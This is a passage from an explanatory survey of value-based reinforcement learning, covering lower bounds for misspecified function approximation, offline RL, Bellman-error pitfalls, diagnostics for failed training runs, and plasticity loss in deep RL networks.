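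d/n + ε²

The first term vanishes as data accumulate, and the second is just the misspecification, with no factor of d or H.

The agent in the tree, however, is looking for the one leaf that an average hides. It needs accurate values along the path a good policy would take, but it does not know that path. Du, Kakade and colleagues describe this as a distribution mismatch, in which the agent could fit its approximator well to any given set of states but cannot tell which set matters. One demonstration by an expert who knows where the prize is reveals the whole route, and they note that imitation needs only a polynomial number of examples in the general linear case too.

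### When a small error does no harm

Two replies appeared within weeks, and both found that the outcome depends on the product ε√d. Lattimore's team first studied a single decision among many actions, with rewards that the features fit to within ε. Their method tests a few actions, chosen so that the features of every other action are a combination of the tested features with moderate coefficients. It then fits the weights by least squares and predicts the remaining rewards. Each prediction combines the errors of the tested actions, so its error can grow by a factor of order √d.

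With 100 features and an approximation error of 0.01, about 630 tests are enough to find an action within roughly 0.30 of the best, whether there are a thousand actions or a trillion. But finding one within about 0.01 of the best can require a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of features.

For longer tasks, Lattimore's team assumed that the features fit the Q-functions of all policies to within ε and that the agent has a simulator it can start from any state. A polynomial number of samples then yields a policy that loses at most a constant times

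ε√d / (1 − γ)²

With 100 features and γ at 0.99, this is 100,000ε before multiplying by the constant. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee is meaningful only when ε is below about 0.001, or one part in 100,000 of the range of values. The team believes that the factor 1/(1 − γ)² cannot be improved.

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, used the *eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of observations that still leaves the next prediction uncertain. They proved that an agent that only needs to come within 1/4 of the best reward learns fast when ε√d is at most 0.01, where ε is the approximation error and d is the number of features. With 100 features and an error of 0.001, it needs fewer than 2,800 trials. The hard construction requires ε√d to be at least √(8 ln k) for k actions, which is about 10.5 for a million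 actions.

Van Roy and Dong interpret this as a difference between informative and uninformative features. A handful of features can fit the rewards very closely only if they reflect something about the task, whereas 11,100 random ones can fit almost any single prize to within 0.1. The results are therefore consistent. In the tree, a guarantee of order ε√d would permit a loss ten times the prize. Van Roy and Dong chose the limit of 0.01 for simplicity, and their full condition allows somewhat larger products, such as 0.02 with 100 features. Neither bound covers the wide range between these values and 10.5, and many practical cases could fall in it.

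### Hardness without any error

Lattimore's team showed that learning is easy with a simulator and features that fit the Q-functions of *all* policies exactly. But an agent such as DQN tries to learn only the optimal Q-function, and there is little reason to expect features that fit it to fit the Q-function of every bad policy too.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that, even when a linear approximator can represent the optimal Q-function exactly, an agent with a simulator still needs, on some problems, a number of queries exponential in either the number of features, d, or the horizon, H.

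The construction again uses nearly perpendicular vectors, this time as the features of a very large set of actions in each state. One action is better than the rest. In the last step its advantage is exponentially small, too small to measure through the randomness in the rewards. The advantage grows by a constant factor with each step back towards the start, but there the agent has to find the right action among exponentially many, which is too many to search.

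The randomness is essential. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2013 that if transitions and rewards are deterministic and the optimal Q-function is exactly linear in d features, an agent needs to take a suboptimal action at most d times, however many episodes it plays. The number of actions also matters. This construction uses far more actions than any Atari game offers, whereas the tree of Du, Kakade and colleagues needs only two.

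### Two candidate functions and a fixed dataset

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot collect new data to test its estimates. Known guarantees for such agents assumed good coverage and either completeness or some other strong condition on the approximator. *Concentrability* is the usual measure of coverage. A value of 16 means that no policy, at any step, visits a state and action more than 16 times as often as they appear in the data. In 2019, Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured that this kind of coverage, together with realizability, would not be enough.

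Foster and colleagues proved the conjecture using a class of only two candidate functions. The task has two actions, the concentrability is at most 16, and the Q-function of every policy is one of the two candidates. Yet any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. With 10¹⁸ states, which is few for a game played from images, choosing between the two functions takes on the order of a million samples. In supervised learning, the number needed would not depend on the number of possible inputs.

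The trouble comes from states in the data that no policy can reach. The agent is not told that they are unreachable. They create misleading correlations with the states that matter, and there are too many states for the dataset to show which lead to which. Foster's team calls this over-coverage. Their second theorem covers datasets that come from real play and contain only reachable states. It uses states that are easy to reach at one step and almost impossible to reach at another. The number of samples needed is then at least on the order of the smallest of three quantities: roughly the cube root of the number of states, an exponential in the concentrability, and an exponential in 1/(1 − γ).

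Completeness would remove the problem, because the number of samples that standard methods need would then depend on the coverage and the size of the class but not on the number of states. It is a strong assumption, but the theorem shows that some extra assumption is necessary.

### Fewer relevant features

One such assumption for agents that gather their own data is *sparsity*, which means that only k of the d features matter on each level of the task, though the agent does not know which. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2024) presents an algorithm that loses only about 2Hε, plus a statistical error that shrinks with more data. The number of samples it needs grows as d to the power k. For 100 features, that factor is 10,000 if two of them matter and 10 billion if five do, so the method is practical only for very small k.

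The obvious approach, learning the last level first and working backwards as bootstrapping does, can double the error at each level. An algorithm that must estimate every action's reward, rather than find one good action, can end up with an error of 2ε where the best fit has ε. Du, Yang and Wang proved that avoiding this doubling requires trying at least 90% of the actions. Over 20 levels, the doublings can multiply the error by about a million, compared with a factor of 40 in their own bound. Their algorithm avoids the build-up by keeping a separate list of candidate weights for each level and eliminating those inconsistent with the data.

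They also proved that a loss of order Hε is close to the best possible. Consider a task in which the right action at each step gives a reward of ε and the wrong one gives nothing. An approximate Q-function that assigns both actions the same value is accurate to within ε, but doesn't show which is right. An agent with only this function and no samples has to guess, and loses about Hε/2. So for long tasks, some loss proportional to the horizon is real and not just a weakness in Singh and Yee's proof. Samples can reduce the loss, but on some problems, reducing it by a factor of T takes a number of samples exponential in T.

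### Weaker goals and weaker assumptions

Recent work either weakens the requirements on the approximator or gives the agent an easier task. van der Laan and Kallus study the easier task of estimating a given policy's value from a fixed dataset. The usual method repeatedly refits the approximator to its own Bellman targets and can diverge without completeness. They change only the weights in the least-squares fit, weighting each transition in proportion to how often the evaluated policy would visit it divided by how often it occurs in the data.

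This restores the contraction that on-policy learning has. In the diverging two-state example, with data split equally between A and B and γ = 0.99, the default weights count B 199 times as heavily as A. Each refit then shrinks w by about 0.9%, whereas equal weights made it grow by 19%. In general, the final error is at most 1/(1 − √γ) times the error of the best possible fit, or about 200 times at γ = 0.99.

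The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Foster's team because it replaces completeness with another assumption, that a second approximator can represent the weights. This is needed because the agent has to estimate them. The proof also requires the average of any two representable functions to be representable, which excludes standard neural networks of fixed size.

Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, study the middle ground between features that fit only the optimal policy's Q-function and features that fit every policy's. They assume the features exactly fit the Q-functions of a limited set of policies, and ask the agent to match the best policy in that set. For a set of greedy policies, this is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. For softmax policies, which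 choose actions at random but favor better-rated ones, they prove a nearly exponential lower bound under a stronger assumption. Both results limit computing time rather than the number of trials, and they apply even if the agent has a simulator.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) drops realizability entirely and seeks only the best policy in a given class, however bad that policy may be. With a simulator that can start from any state, the number of samples needed depends on the *spanning capacity* of the class, roughly the largest number of different state-action pairs that its policies can reach at one step in a deterministic environment. In the tree, policies made of 20 free signs can reach all million leaves, while a class of 100 fixed policies can reach at most 100 leaves, and the agent can try each policy.

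Spanning capacity is less decisive than the VC dimension, a similar measure that settles whether a class is learnable in supervised learning. Li shows that a small spanning capacity is no longer enough for learning when the agent has to begin every episode from the start, as it usually does.

Other recent guarantees keep misspecification as an explicit term. Hong and colleagues prove such guarantees for agents that are penalized for moving away from a reference policy. Their main results require the size of the misspecification to be known in advance, but someone applying the method would have to guess it. Their theorem for tasks of several steps also assumes that the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable.

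### From linear features to neural networks

The lower bounds also apply to neural networks if we know only that some network approximately fits the Q-functions. A network can represent any weighted sum of features, so knowing this cannot make learning easier than knowing that a linear approximator fits them equally well. Du, Kakade and colleagues add that modern networks have very wide layers, which makes d large and √(H/d) small, so even a close fit might not be close enough.

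This result is less alarming for typical game-playing agents. With 512 features in the last layer and an error of 0.1, the exponential term in the bound is exp(0.32), or about 1.4, which is too small to rule anything out. With 100,000 features, the term is over 10²⁷, and the depth of the tree becomes the limit instead. Even then, the theorem establishes only that *some* problem with such features is hard. The features in the tree are random and unrelated to the prize, while a network adjusts its features to the rewards it receives. Breakout also gives a reward for each brick, so an agent gets useful feedback long before it finishes a good game.

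The upper bounds carry over poorly to neural networks. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) reports that the eluder dimension is already exponential for a single ReLU neuron, a unit that outputs its weighted input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. It calls the measure overly pessimistic, because a different algorithm does better on that class. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns against applying the guarantees for linear problems to features from an arbitrary deep network, because the guarantees' assumptions no longer hold.

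Even where a guarantee applies, it can call for far more experience than is used in practice. For problems whose rewards and transitions are both linear in the features, Steier cites a bound of order d³H⁴/ε² episodes, where ε is now the permitted loss. With 100 features (d), 100 steps per episode (H) and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 100, that is 10¹⁴ episodes before constants and logarithms. DQN trains on an Atari game for 50 million steps in total. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* observes that guarantees in this field typically arrive after practitioners have shown that an algorithm works.

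Most of these theorems also measure the approximator by its largest error over all states. A network therefore counts as badly misspecified if it is very wrong on one screen the agent will never see, even if it is accurate on every screen the agent will see. But the average error over the replay buffer can be small even when the error is large on a rare screen where the choice of action decides the game.

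Steier writes that completeness can rarely be checked in practice, but proposes a partial test for linear approximators, which is to fit value functions to data from a random policy and measure how far they violate the Bellman equation on held-out data. If the violation grows with the horizon, the approximator is misspecified. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because data from random play can lack nearly all the states that a good player reaches. In Breakout, for example, random play breaks hardly any bricks.

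## When training fails in practice, is the approximator to blame?

An agent that still plays badly after millions of steps may have a network that is too small for the task, but it may also have too little data, or data from the wrong states. The optimiser may have fitted the targets poorly, or the agent may estimate values well but choose bad actions from them. Sometimes the cause is a bug. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) describes a tool that looks for coding errors such as a wrongly calculated Q-learning target.

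All of these faults lower the score, so researchers cannot identify the cause from the score alone. They separate the causes by replacing one part of the algorithm with a perfect version, called an *oracle*, or by changing one part while keeping the others fixed.

### Replacing parts of Q-learning with exact ones

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) studied fitted Q-iteration, the repeated refitting to Bellman targets from the last section. They used eight problems small enough to compute the true values, including grid mazes, a pendulum and a random graph of 256 states. Their first version used the environment's rules and trained on every state and action, so it had no sampling error. They then trained it only on samples, and finally added a replay buffer, which makes the algorithm very similar to DQN.

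The exact version isolates the effect of the network. Fu's team compared the error in the learned values with the error of the same network fitted directly to the true values. The error in the direct fit comes from the limits of what the network can represent, and any further error comes from bootstrapping. Small networks had a lot of this further error, so they could represent better values than the ones they learned. This is probably because a bootstrapping network has to fit all the intermediate targets as well as the final values, as the last section explained. Large networks mostly avoided both kinds of error. Values diverged in only 0.9% of the experiments with networks.

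Too little data also caused failures. With a network of two 256-unit layers, more samples led to faster learning and a better final policy. Too many gradient steps per sample made the agent learn quickly at first and then overfit, while too few made it learn slowly. When an oracle picked the best moment to stop fitting in each round, returns rose modestly. Large networks beat small ones despite the overfitting.

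Changing targets and changing training data, two commonly suspected causes of failure, mattered less on these problems. Making the targets change more slowly usually just slowed learning, although it slightly improved the final result for the two smallest networks. How much the training data changed between rounds had little correlation with the return.

Which data the agent trained on made a large difference. In the exact experiments, the best results came from weightings that spread the updates over many states and actions. The version with a replay buffer gave a less tidy picture. These are average returns over five seeds, as a fraction of the best policy's return:

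| Weighting of the updates | Two layers of 16 units | Two layers of 64 units |
|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer, no reweighting | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| All states and actions equally | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| By how often the best policy visits them | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| By how often the current policy visits them | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that training works best on broad data rather than on-policy data. The table supports this only in part, since equal weighting barely helped and the current policy's weighting did best with the smaller network. The broad weightings may have done well in the exact experiments because the agent saw every state whatever the weighting.

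### Good features with shifted data

In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) ruled out the usual explanation for failed training, that the approximator is too weak. They trained agents on six control tasks with DQN or TD3 and kept each final policy. They used the outputs of the last hidden layer of each agent's value network as fixed features. These features should be able to represent the policy's values well, because the network had just used them to estimate those values.

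The researchers then estimated the policy's values from a fixed dataset, starting with a million steps of the policy's own behaviour. They added steps from random play without removing any of the original data. The table shows the typical error of least-squares TD, a method that solves for the weights directly:

| Data | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million steps from the policy | 2.2 | 13.9 |
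| The same, plus 0.5 million random steps | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| The same, plus 1 million random steps | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| The same, plus 2 million random steps | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The true values averaged 321 for the hopper and 337 for the walker, so the walker's error grew from about 4% to 20% of the average true value. Fitted Q-iteration also got worse, and when the extra data came from weaker policies instead of random play, its error sometimes grew exponentially from one round to the next.

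Each round of refitting multiplies the remaining error by a matrix that depends on the features and the data. The error grows if the matrix stretches it in some direction. Bellman completeness would prevent this, and so would data close enough to the policy's own behaviour. But the second condition is very strict. At γ = 0.99, it requires that the average squared size of the features one step ahead be at most about 2% larger, along any direction, than that of the features in the data.

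Errors of this size can make the values useless for choosing a policy. Wang's team compared each policy with four worse ones, making 24 comparisons across the six tasks. The estimation error was smaller than the real difference between the two policies in only five comparisons, four of them on the half-cheetah. The error exceeded 1,000 in nine. These results somewhat overstate the accuracy possible in practice, because the researchers used the true values to choose the regularisation strength, and someone with only a dataset would not have those values.

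The experiment shows that an agent can fail to learn the values even when its features can represent them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary deep agents, whose networks can change their features during training. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies such networks using a passive agent that learns from data gathered by another, active agent. The active agent rarely takes actions it considers bad, so the passive agent has little data to correct its own estimates of those actions' values. A neural network can extrapolate wrongly to actions that are rare but present in the data, and the error can persist even with unlimited samples.

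Random data hurt in Wang's experiment, but broad data helped in Fu's exact experiment. The approximators may explain the difference. A large network can fit its targets almost everywhere, so wider coverage gives it more information. With a weighted sum of fixed features, a better fit in some states can mean a worse fit in others, so extra data from irrelevant states can make the estimates worse where they matter.

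### Why a small Bellman error can hide bad values

On most tasks nobody knows the true values, so estimates can't be checked against them. The *Bellman error*, the difference between an estimate and its target, can be measured instead. If it is zero for every state and action, the estimates are correct. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed that a small Bellman error is a much weaker guarantee of accuracy.

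Suppose that a task never ends and γ is 0.99. If every value is 1 too high, each estimate is off by 1 and each target by 0.99, so most of the error cancels:

| Error in the values | Average size of the Bellman error |
|---|---|
| Every value is 1 too high | 0.01 |
| Each value is 1 too high or 1 too low at random | 1 |
| Every value is 100 too high | 1 |

The first two sets of values are equally inaccurate, but their Bellman errors differ by a factor of 100. The last two have the same Bellman error, but the value error of one is 100 times that of the other. In general, when the average Bellman error is 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100, with both averages taken over the policy's own data.

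Even that limit disappears when data are missing. Suppose that state A leads to state B, all rewards are zero, and the dataset contains the step from A to B but nothing from B onwards. Both states are truly worth 0. If the agent values A at 99 and B at 100, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the target for A is 0.99 × 100 = 99. The Bellman error is zero on the whole dataset, and nothing in the data contradicts the value of B. The same is true for any other value of B, provided the agent values A at 0.99 times that number.

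The researchers tested this on five simulated robots by estimating the values of a trained policy. One method, Baird's remedy for divergence, minimised the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, held the target fixed during each round. On the humanoid, the results were as follows, with the value error as a share of the average true value:

| Data | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
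|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy itself | Direct minimisation | 1.11 | 6% |
| From the policy itself | Fitted Q-evaluation | 45.6 | 2% |
| Half the actions random | Direct minimisation | 0.07 | 63% |
| Half the actions random | Fitted Q-evaluation | 484 | 10% |

On the noisier data, minimising the Bellman error directly produced a lower Bellman error than fitted Q-evaluation but a value error ten times higher. Fitted Q-evaluation was more accurate on every off-policy dataset for all five robots. The networks could fit the Bellman equation on the data, so the value errors came from the objective and the transitions missing from the data.

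The Bellman error can still help compare value functions trained by the same method. Fujimoto and colleagues found that, among such functions, it correlated strongly with the value error on data from the policy itself. It was unreliable for ranking different methods.

### From values to actions

An agent with accurate values can still act badly, particularly when actions are continuous and it cannot compare all of them. It then needs a second step, *policy extraction*, to turn the values into a policy. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, separated the two steps by training them on different amounts of data. If more data for the policy raises the score but more data for the values does not, policy extraction is limiting the agent's performance.

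They ran 15,488 experiments on eight offline tasks and compared three kinds of extraction. *Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) is the weighted imitation of recorded actions described earlier. DDPG+BC moves the policy towards actions with higher values but penalises departures from the recorded behaviour. The third method samples several actions from a policy trained to imitate the recorded actions and picks the one with the highest value.

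DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. On a walking task with varied, low-quality data, it scored 191 and AWR scored 99, although both used the same kind of value function. One reason is that a few actions can dominate AWR's training, leaving most of the data with little effect. An action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e².

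Value learning mattered more on a large maze with rare rewards. With one way of learning values, all three methods of extracting a policy scored 0, while with another they scored between 12 and 24. Better extraction cannot help if the values contain no useful information.

Park's team also compared the agents' actions with an expert's on three sets of states: the training data, held-out data, and the states the agents visited when acting. They then let the agents keep learning in the environment. In many tasks, the actions improved only on the visited states. This suggests that the agents already acted about as well as they could on familiar states and failed on unfamiliar ones. But the new experience also trained the value function, so this experiment does not show that the policy network alone was at fault.

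*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) kept IQL's value-learning rule but replaced its policy step with one that proposes imitated actions and picks the highest-valued one. Average success on 30 tasks rose from 48% to 68%, which is good evidence that the old policy step failed to make good use of the learned values. The result does not settle which extraction method is best, since a very similar method usually performed worse than DDPG+BC in 2024.

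A method's value estimates can also look good when its success rate is low. *Beyond Success Rates* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026), the current version of a study of offline settings, tested whether each method's advantage estimates ranked a goal that the recorded agent later reached above a random goal. On a task where a robot arm handles several objects, QRL did this more reliably than GCIQL, a bootstrapping method. Yet QRL's best success rate was 22%, against 87% for GCIQL.

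### Do more data and larger networks fix it?

Value learning can still fail with much more data, although the 2024 results might suggest that it is mostly solved. In a follow-up, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) gave offline agents up to a billion steps of data on four long robot tasks, a thousand times the usual amount. They supplied exact positions instead of images and checked that similar data were good enough to solve easier versions of the tasks. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all of them failed completely at arranging eight cubes. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, helped on some tasks but not on that one.

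To find the cause, the researchers built a combination-lock task with a known solution. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared two versions of DQN on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. One version used a single real reward before the bootstrapped guess, and the other used 64. Both fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step version had much larger errors in its values, and these grew with distance from the goal.

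Small errors add up along the chain. On the longest lock, one-step learning passes values through about 4,096 targets, so if each target adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error is about 41. When each target includes 64 real rewards, values pass through only about 64 targets, and the total error is about 0.64. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks made little or no difference in the experiment.

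Shortening the chain also helped on the robot tasks, with the original network size. The best method, SHARSA, chooses intermediate goals and learns values over longer jumps. It was the only one with meaningful success on all four tasks, though it did not master them all. Network size is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although an even larger network with more careful tuning might have done better. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from short segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data.

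### Checks for a failed run

Someone with a failed agent usually has no oracle, but several cheaper checks can narrow down the cause:

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare values with the limit set by the rewards | Some estimates are impossible | Whether estimates within the limit are right |
| Compare predicted with realised returns | The values are too high or too low for the current policy | Whether a better policy exists |
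| Measure residuals on held-out data | The network has overfitted its targets | Whether the targets are right |
| Refit the same targets with a larger network | The original network was too small | Whether the data cover the right states |
| Keep the values and change the policy extraction | The old extraction wasted useful values | Whether better values would help more |
| Train with many seeds | The failure is typical or just bad luck | What caused it |

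The first check should use the tightest limit the task allows. The ±100 limit from the soft-divergence test is often too loose. If the only reward is a single 1 at the end, no true value can exceed 1, so an estimate of 60 must be wrong even though it falls within ±100.

The second check compares the agent's predicted value for each action it takes with the discounted rewards that follow. The rewards need the same clipping as in training, and the episodes have to run to the end. Averages can hide errors: if the agent predicts 5 in two states whose true values are 0 and 10, its average prediction is correct although both predictions are off by 5. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) addresses this by training a second model on a small sample of the policy's behaviour to predict where the value estimates are wrong. Grouping the estimates by predicted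 error and correcting each group made them more accurate in every environment tested. The correction works without identifying whether the errors came from the network, the data or incomplete training.

Held-out residuals are easy to misread when the environment is random. Suppose an action earns 0 or 2 with equal probability and the episode then ends. Its correct value is 1, but even with that value the residual on every transition is 1 or −1. Comparing training and held-out residuals is therefore more informative than looking at either alone. The held-out data should come from separate episodes, because neighbouring screens are nearly identical. Steier recommends checking coverage separately, by estimating how well the data match the states and actions the new policy would visit, and not deploying the policy if the match is poor.

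The refitting check works best as an ordinary supervised problem with frozen targets. It should include a fresh network of the original size. If that network also fits much better than the trained one, size is not the problem, and the old network may have lost some of its ability to learn, which the next section covers. Repeating the whole training run with a larger network is a less clear test, because a better score could mean either that the small network could not represent good values, or that it could but bootstrapping did not find them, as in Fu's experiments.

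Detecting failures that occur in only some runs takes many random seeds. If 30% of runs fail, there is about a 17% chance that five runs will all succeed and the problem will go unnoticed. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) uses control tasks with a known best policy, so it can measure exactly how far each agent falls short. For several algorithms, some results were orders of magnitude further from the optimum than others, but the averages did not show this.

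## How do the size and design of the network change learning?

In supervised learning, a network with more parameters usually performs better. For a long time, this wasn't true of agents that learn values, and enlarging their networks often made them worse. Van Hasselt's team found in 2018 that larger networks had more runaway values under plain Q-learning. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues noted in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) that researchers working on continuous control had mostly kept their networks small and improved the algorithms instead.

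An agent's network computes its own training targets, unlike a classifier, so any instability from extra parameters also distorts what the network learns next. Nauman's team saw this when they trained the same algorithm with different networks to control a simulated dog. With a plain network, the final return was 167 and the average Q-value was 120,000, although no return in these tasks can exceed 1,000. A network built for stability had a final return of 764 and an average Q-value of 58.

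### One wide network or five ordinary ones

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* compared two ways of adding parameters to BBF, the strong 2023 agent mentioned earlier. One variant has a network five times as wide. The other trains five networks of the original size and averages their Q-values, both to choose actions and to compute targets. Each agent played the 26 games of Atari 100k five times:

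| Agent | Parameters | IQM | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF, widened | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.03 times as long |
| Five BBF networks, averaged | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.11 times as long |

(BBF scores lower here than the 1.045 given earlier because the researchers could afford only two updates per step, and BBF does best with eight.)

Averaging reduces the noise in the targets. In the earlier example of two actions worth 0, with errors of plus or minus 1, the higher estimate averaged 0.5. If each estimate is the mean of five independent ones, the higher estimate averages about 0.25. The real reduction is probably smaller, because all five networks learn from the play of one shared policy and so make related errors. Averaging also accounts for part of the extra computation, since each network's targets are computed from the Q-values of all five, which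 takes 25 evaluations per update instead of one.

The widened network kept the settings chosen for the smaller one, so its score reflects widening without retuning. Even so, it beat the original on 11 of the 26 games. The five-network agent also dropped BBF's target network and double Q-learning, so it differs from BBF in more than how it arranges its parameters. Both variants' scores differ from BBF's by about 14%, which is too little to detect reliably with five runs per game, by Agarwal's estimates. The gap of a third between the two large agents is better supported.

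### How a network stops learning

A network can also get worse at learning as training goes on, which researchers call *plasticity loss*. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) produced an extreme case in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used SAC to train a four-legged robot to run. After the agent had collected 100 transitions, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those transitions, then resumed normal training with one update per step. The agent still had not recovered nearly a million steps later.

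An agent that behaves badly also collects poor data, so the data could have caused the failure. To check, Nikishin's team took an agent that failed because it made nine updates per step and gave its replay buffer to a new agent with fresh networks and the same settings. The new agent's returns quickly approached the best possible. The old agent had collected good enough data but could no longer learn from it.

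Nikishin's team calls this overfitting to early experience. Another part of the explanation is that some units stop working. The usual kind, a ReLU unit, outputs 0 when its weighted input is negative. If that happens on every screen, gradient descent no longer changes the unit's incoming weights.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted such units. They score each unit as follows:

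score = average size of the unit's output / average size for all units in its layer

A unit is *dormant* if its score is at or below a threshold. In a layer of four units with average outputs of 2, 1.5, 0.46 and 0.04, the layer's average is 1, so the last unit has a score of 0.04 and is dormant at a threshold of 0.1.

In DQN, the share of dormant units rose steadily during training. Sokar's team looked for the cause by fixing either the data or the targets:

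| Training | Share of dormant units |
|---|---|
| Photographs with fixed labels | Falls |
| Photographs with labels reshuffled from time to time | Rises, with a jump at each reshuffle |
| Fixed Atari dataset, ordinary moving targets | Rises |
| Fixed Atari dataset, fixed random targets | Falls |

This is good evidence that moving targets are the main cause and that changing data matter much less. Moving targets did little harm to returns on the small problems in the last section, but Atari agents train for much longer, so the damage may have time to build up.

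Removing the dormant units left DQN's scores unchanged, so those units contribute nothing to the current policy. The harm appears when the network has to learn something new. Sokar's team trained a network with many dormant units to copy the outputs of a strong agent, and its performance got worse, while a fresh network kept improving on the same task. Raising the replay ratio, the number of updates per step, produced more dormant units, which helps explain why agents often collapse when researchers raise it. Doubling or quadrupling the width of DQN's layers left the percentage of dormant units about the same and improved scores only slightly.

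### Losing the ability to walk

Plasticity loss can occur without a replay buffer. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, to make a simulated ant walk. In one experiment, they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. In another, they kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. These results are averages over 100 and 30 runs respectively, so a few unlucky seeds cannot explain them.

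During the constant-friction experiment, most of the network's units went dormant and its weights kept growing. Large weights change slowly relative to their size because Adam moves each weight by a similar amount per update. A step of 0.0003 changes a weight of 0.03 by 1%, but a weight of 3 by only 0.01%.

Dohare's team found the same decline in supervised learning when the task kept changing. They trained a network to tell photographs of two things apart, such as cats and houses, then trained it on a new pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. Each task had 1,200 training images, and the network went through them 250 times. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear model or worse, at every learning rate tested. The tasks did not get harder, so the network had become worse at learning.

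### Resets, weight decay and normalisation

Nikishin's remedy is to reset the network's last layers to new random parameters at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. The agent forgets what those layers learned but can relearn it from the stored data, often within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful.

| Agent | Layers reset | IQM without resets | IQM with resets |
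|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari 100k | Last of 5, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, Control Suite | All, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, Control Suite from images | Last 3 of 7, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

Each figure uses the best replay ratio and number of real rewards that the team tried. With 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's score and helped some runs recover after values had grown far too large. But they did not help on every task, and the score drops sharply after each reset, which could be dangerous on a real robot. Resets also add two settings, which are the layers to reset and how often to reset them.

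A gentler method replaces only the units that have stopped working. Sokar's team gives each dormant unit new incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes. With this method, DQN benefited from higher replay ratios instead of collapsing. Replacing random units or the most active ones made it collapse. Dohare's version, *continual backpropagation*, replaces the least useful units one at a time. It measures a unit's usefulness by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. In one network, it replaced a unit in a 512-unit layer about once every 200 updates. Together with a small penalty on large weights, it kept the ant improving throughout the 50 million steps.

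*Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which counters their growth. It reduced the damage in Dohare's ant experiments, but it made the weights so small that the agent could not settle on good behaviour. The evidence on whether it can replace resets is mixed. Sokar's team found that weight decay and resets worked about equally well for DQN on 17 Atari games, and that recycling dormant units worked better than either. Nikishin's team found that resets solved the problem but a penalty on large weights did not.

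*Layer normalisation* subtracts the average of a layer's signals and divides by their standard deviation. Signals of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as do signals of 100, 200 and 300, so the signals no longer grow with the weights. It helped PPO in the tests by Tanaka and Mahmood described earlier, but Dohare's team found that normalisation, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and Adam made plasticity loss worse. The large networks described below use normalisation successfully, but they combine it with other remedies and train for only about a million steps, which may be too short for plasticity loss to appear.

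### Sorting values into bins

The loss function, which measures how far an estimate is from its target, also affects whether a larger network helps. DQN outputs one number per action and is trained to reduce the squared error. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (*Stop Regressing*, 2024) replaced this with classification. They divided the range of possible values into bins and had the network output a probability for each bin. The Q-value is the average of the bins' values, weighted by these probabilities.

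The target also has to become a set of probabilities. Suppose the bins are centred on whole numbers and the target is 4.6. The *two-hot* method puts 40% on bin 4 and 60% on bin 5, so the average is 4.6. *HL-Gauss* centres a bell curve on 4.6 and gives each bin the area under the part of the curve that lies over it. With the usual width of 0.75 bins, bins 3 to 6 get about 7%, 38%, 44% and 11%, and the average is again 4.6. The network then learns by reducing the *cross-entropy*, the loss that supervised classifiers use.

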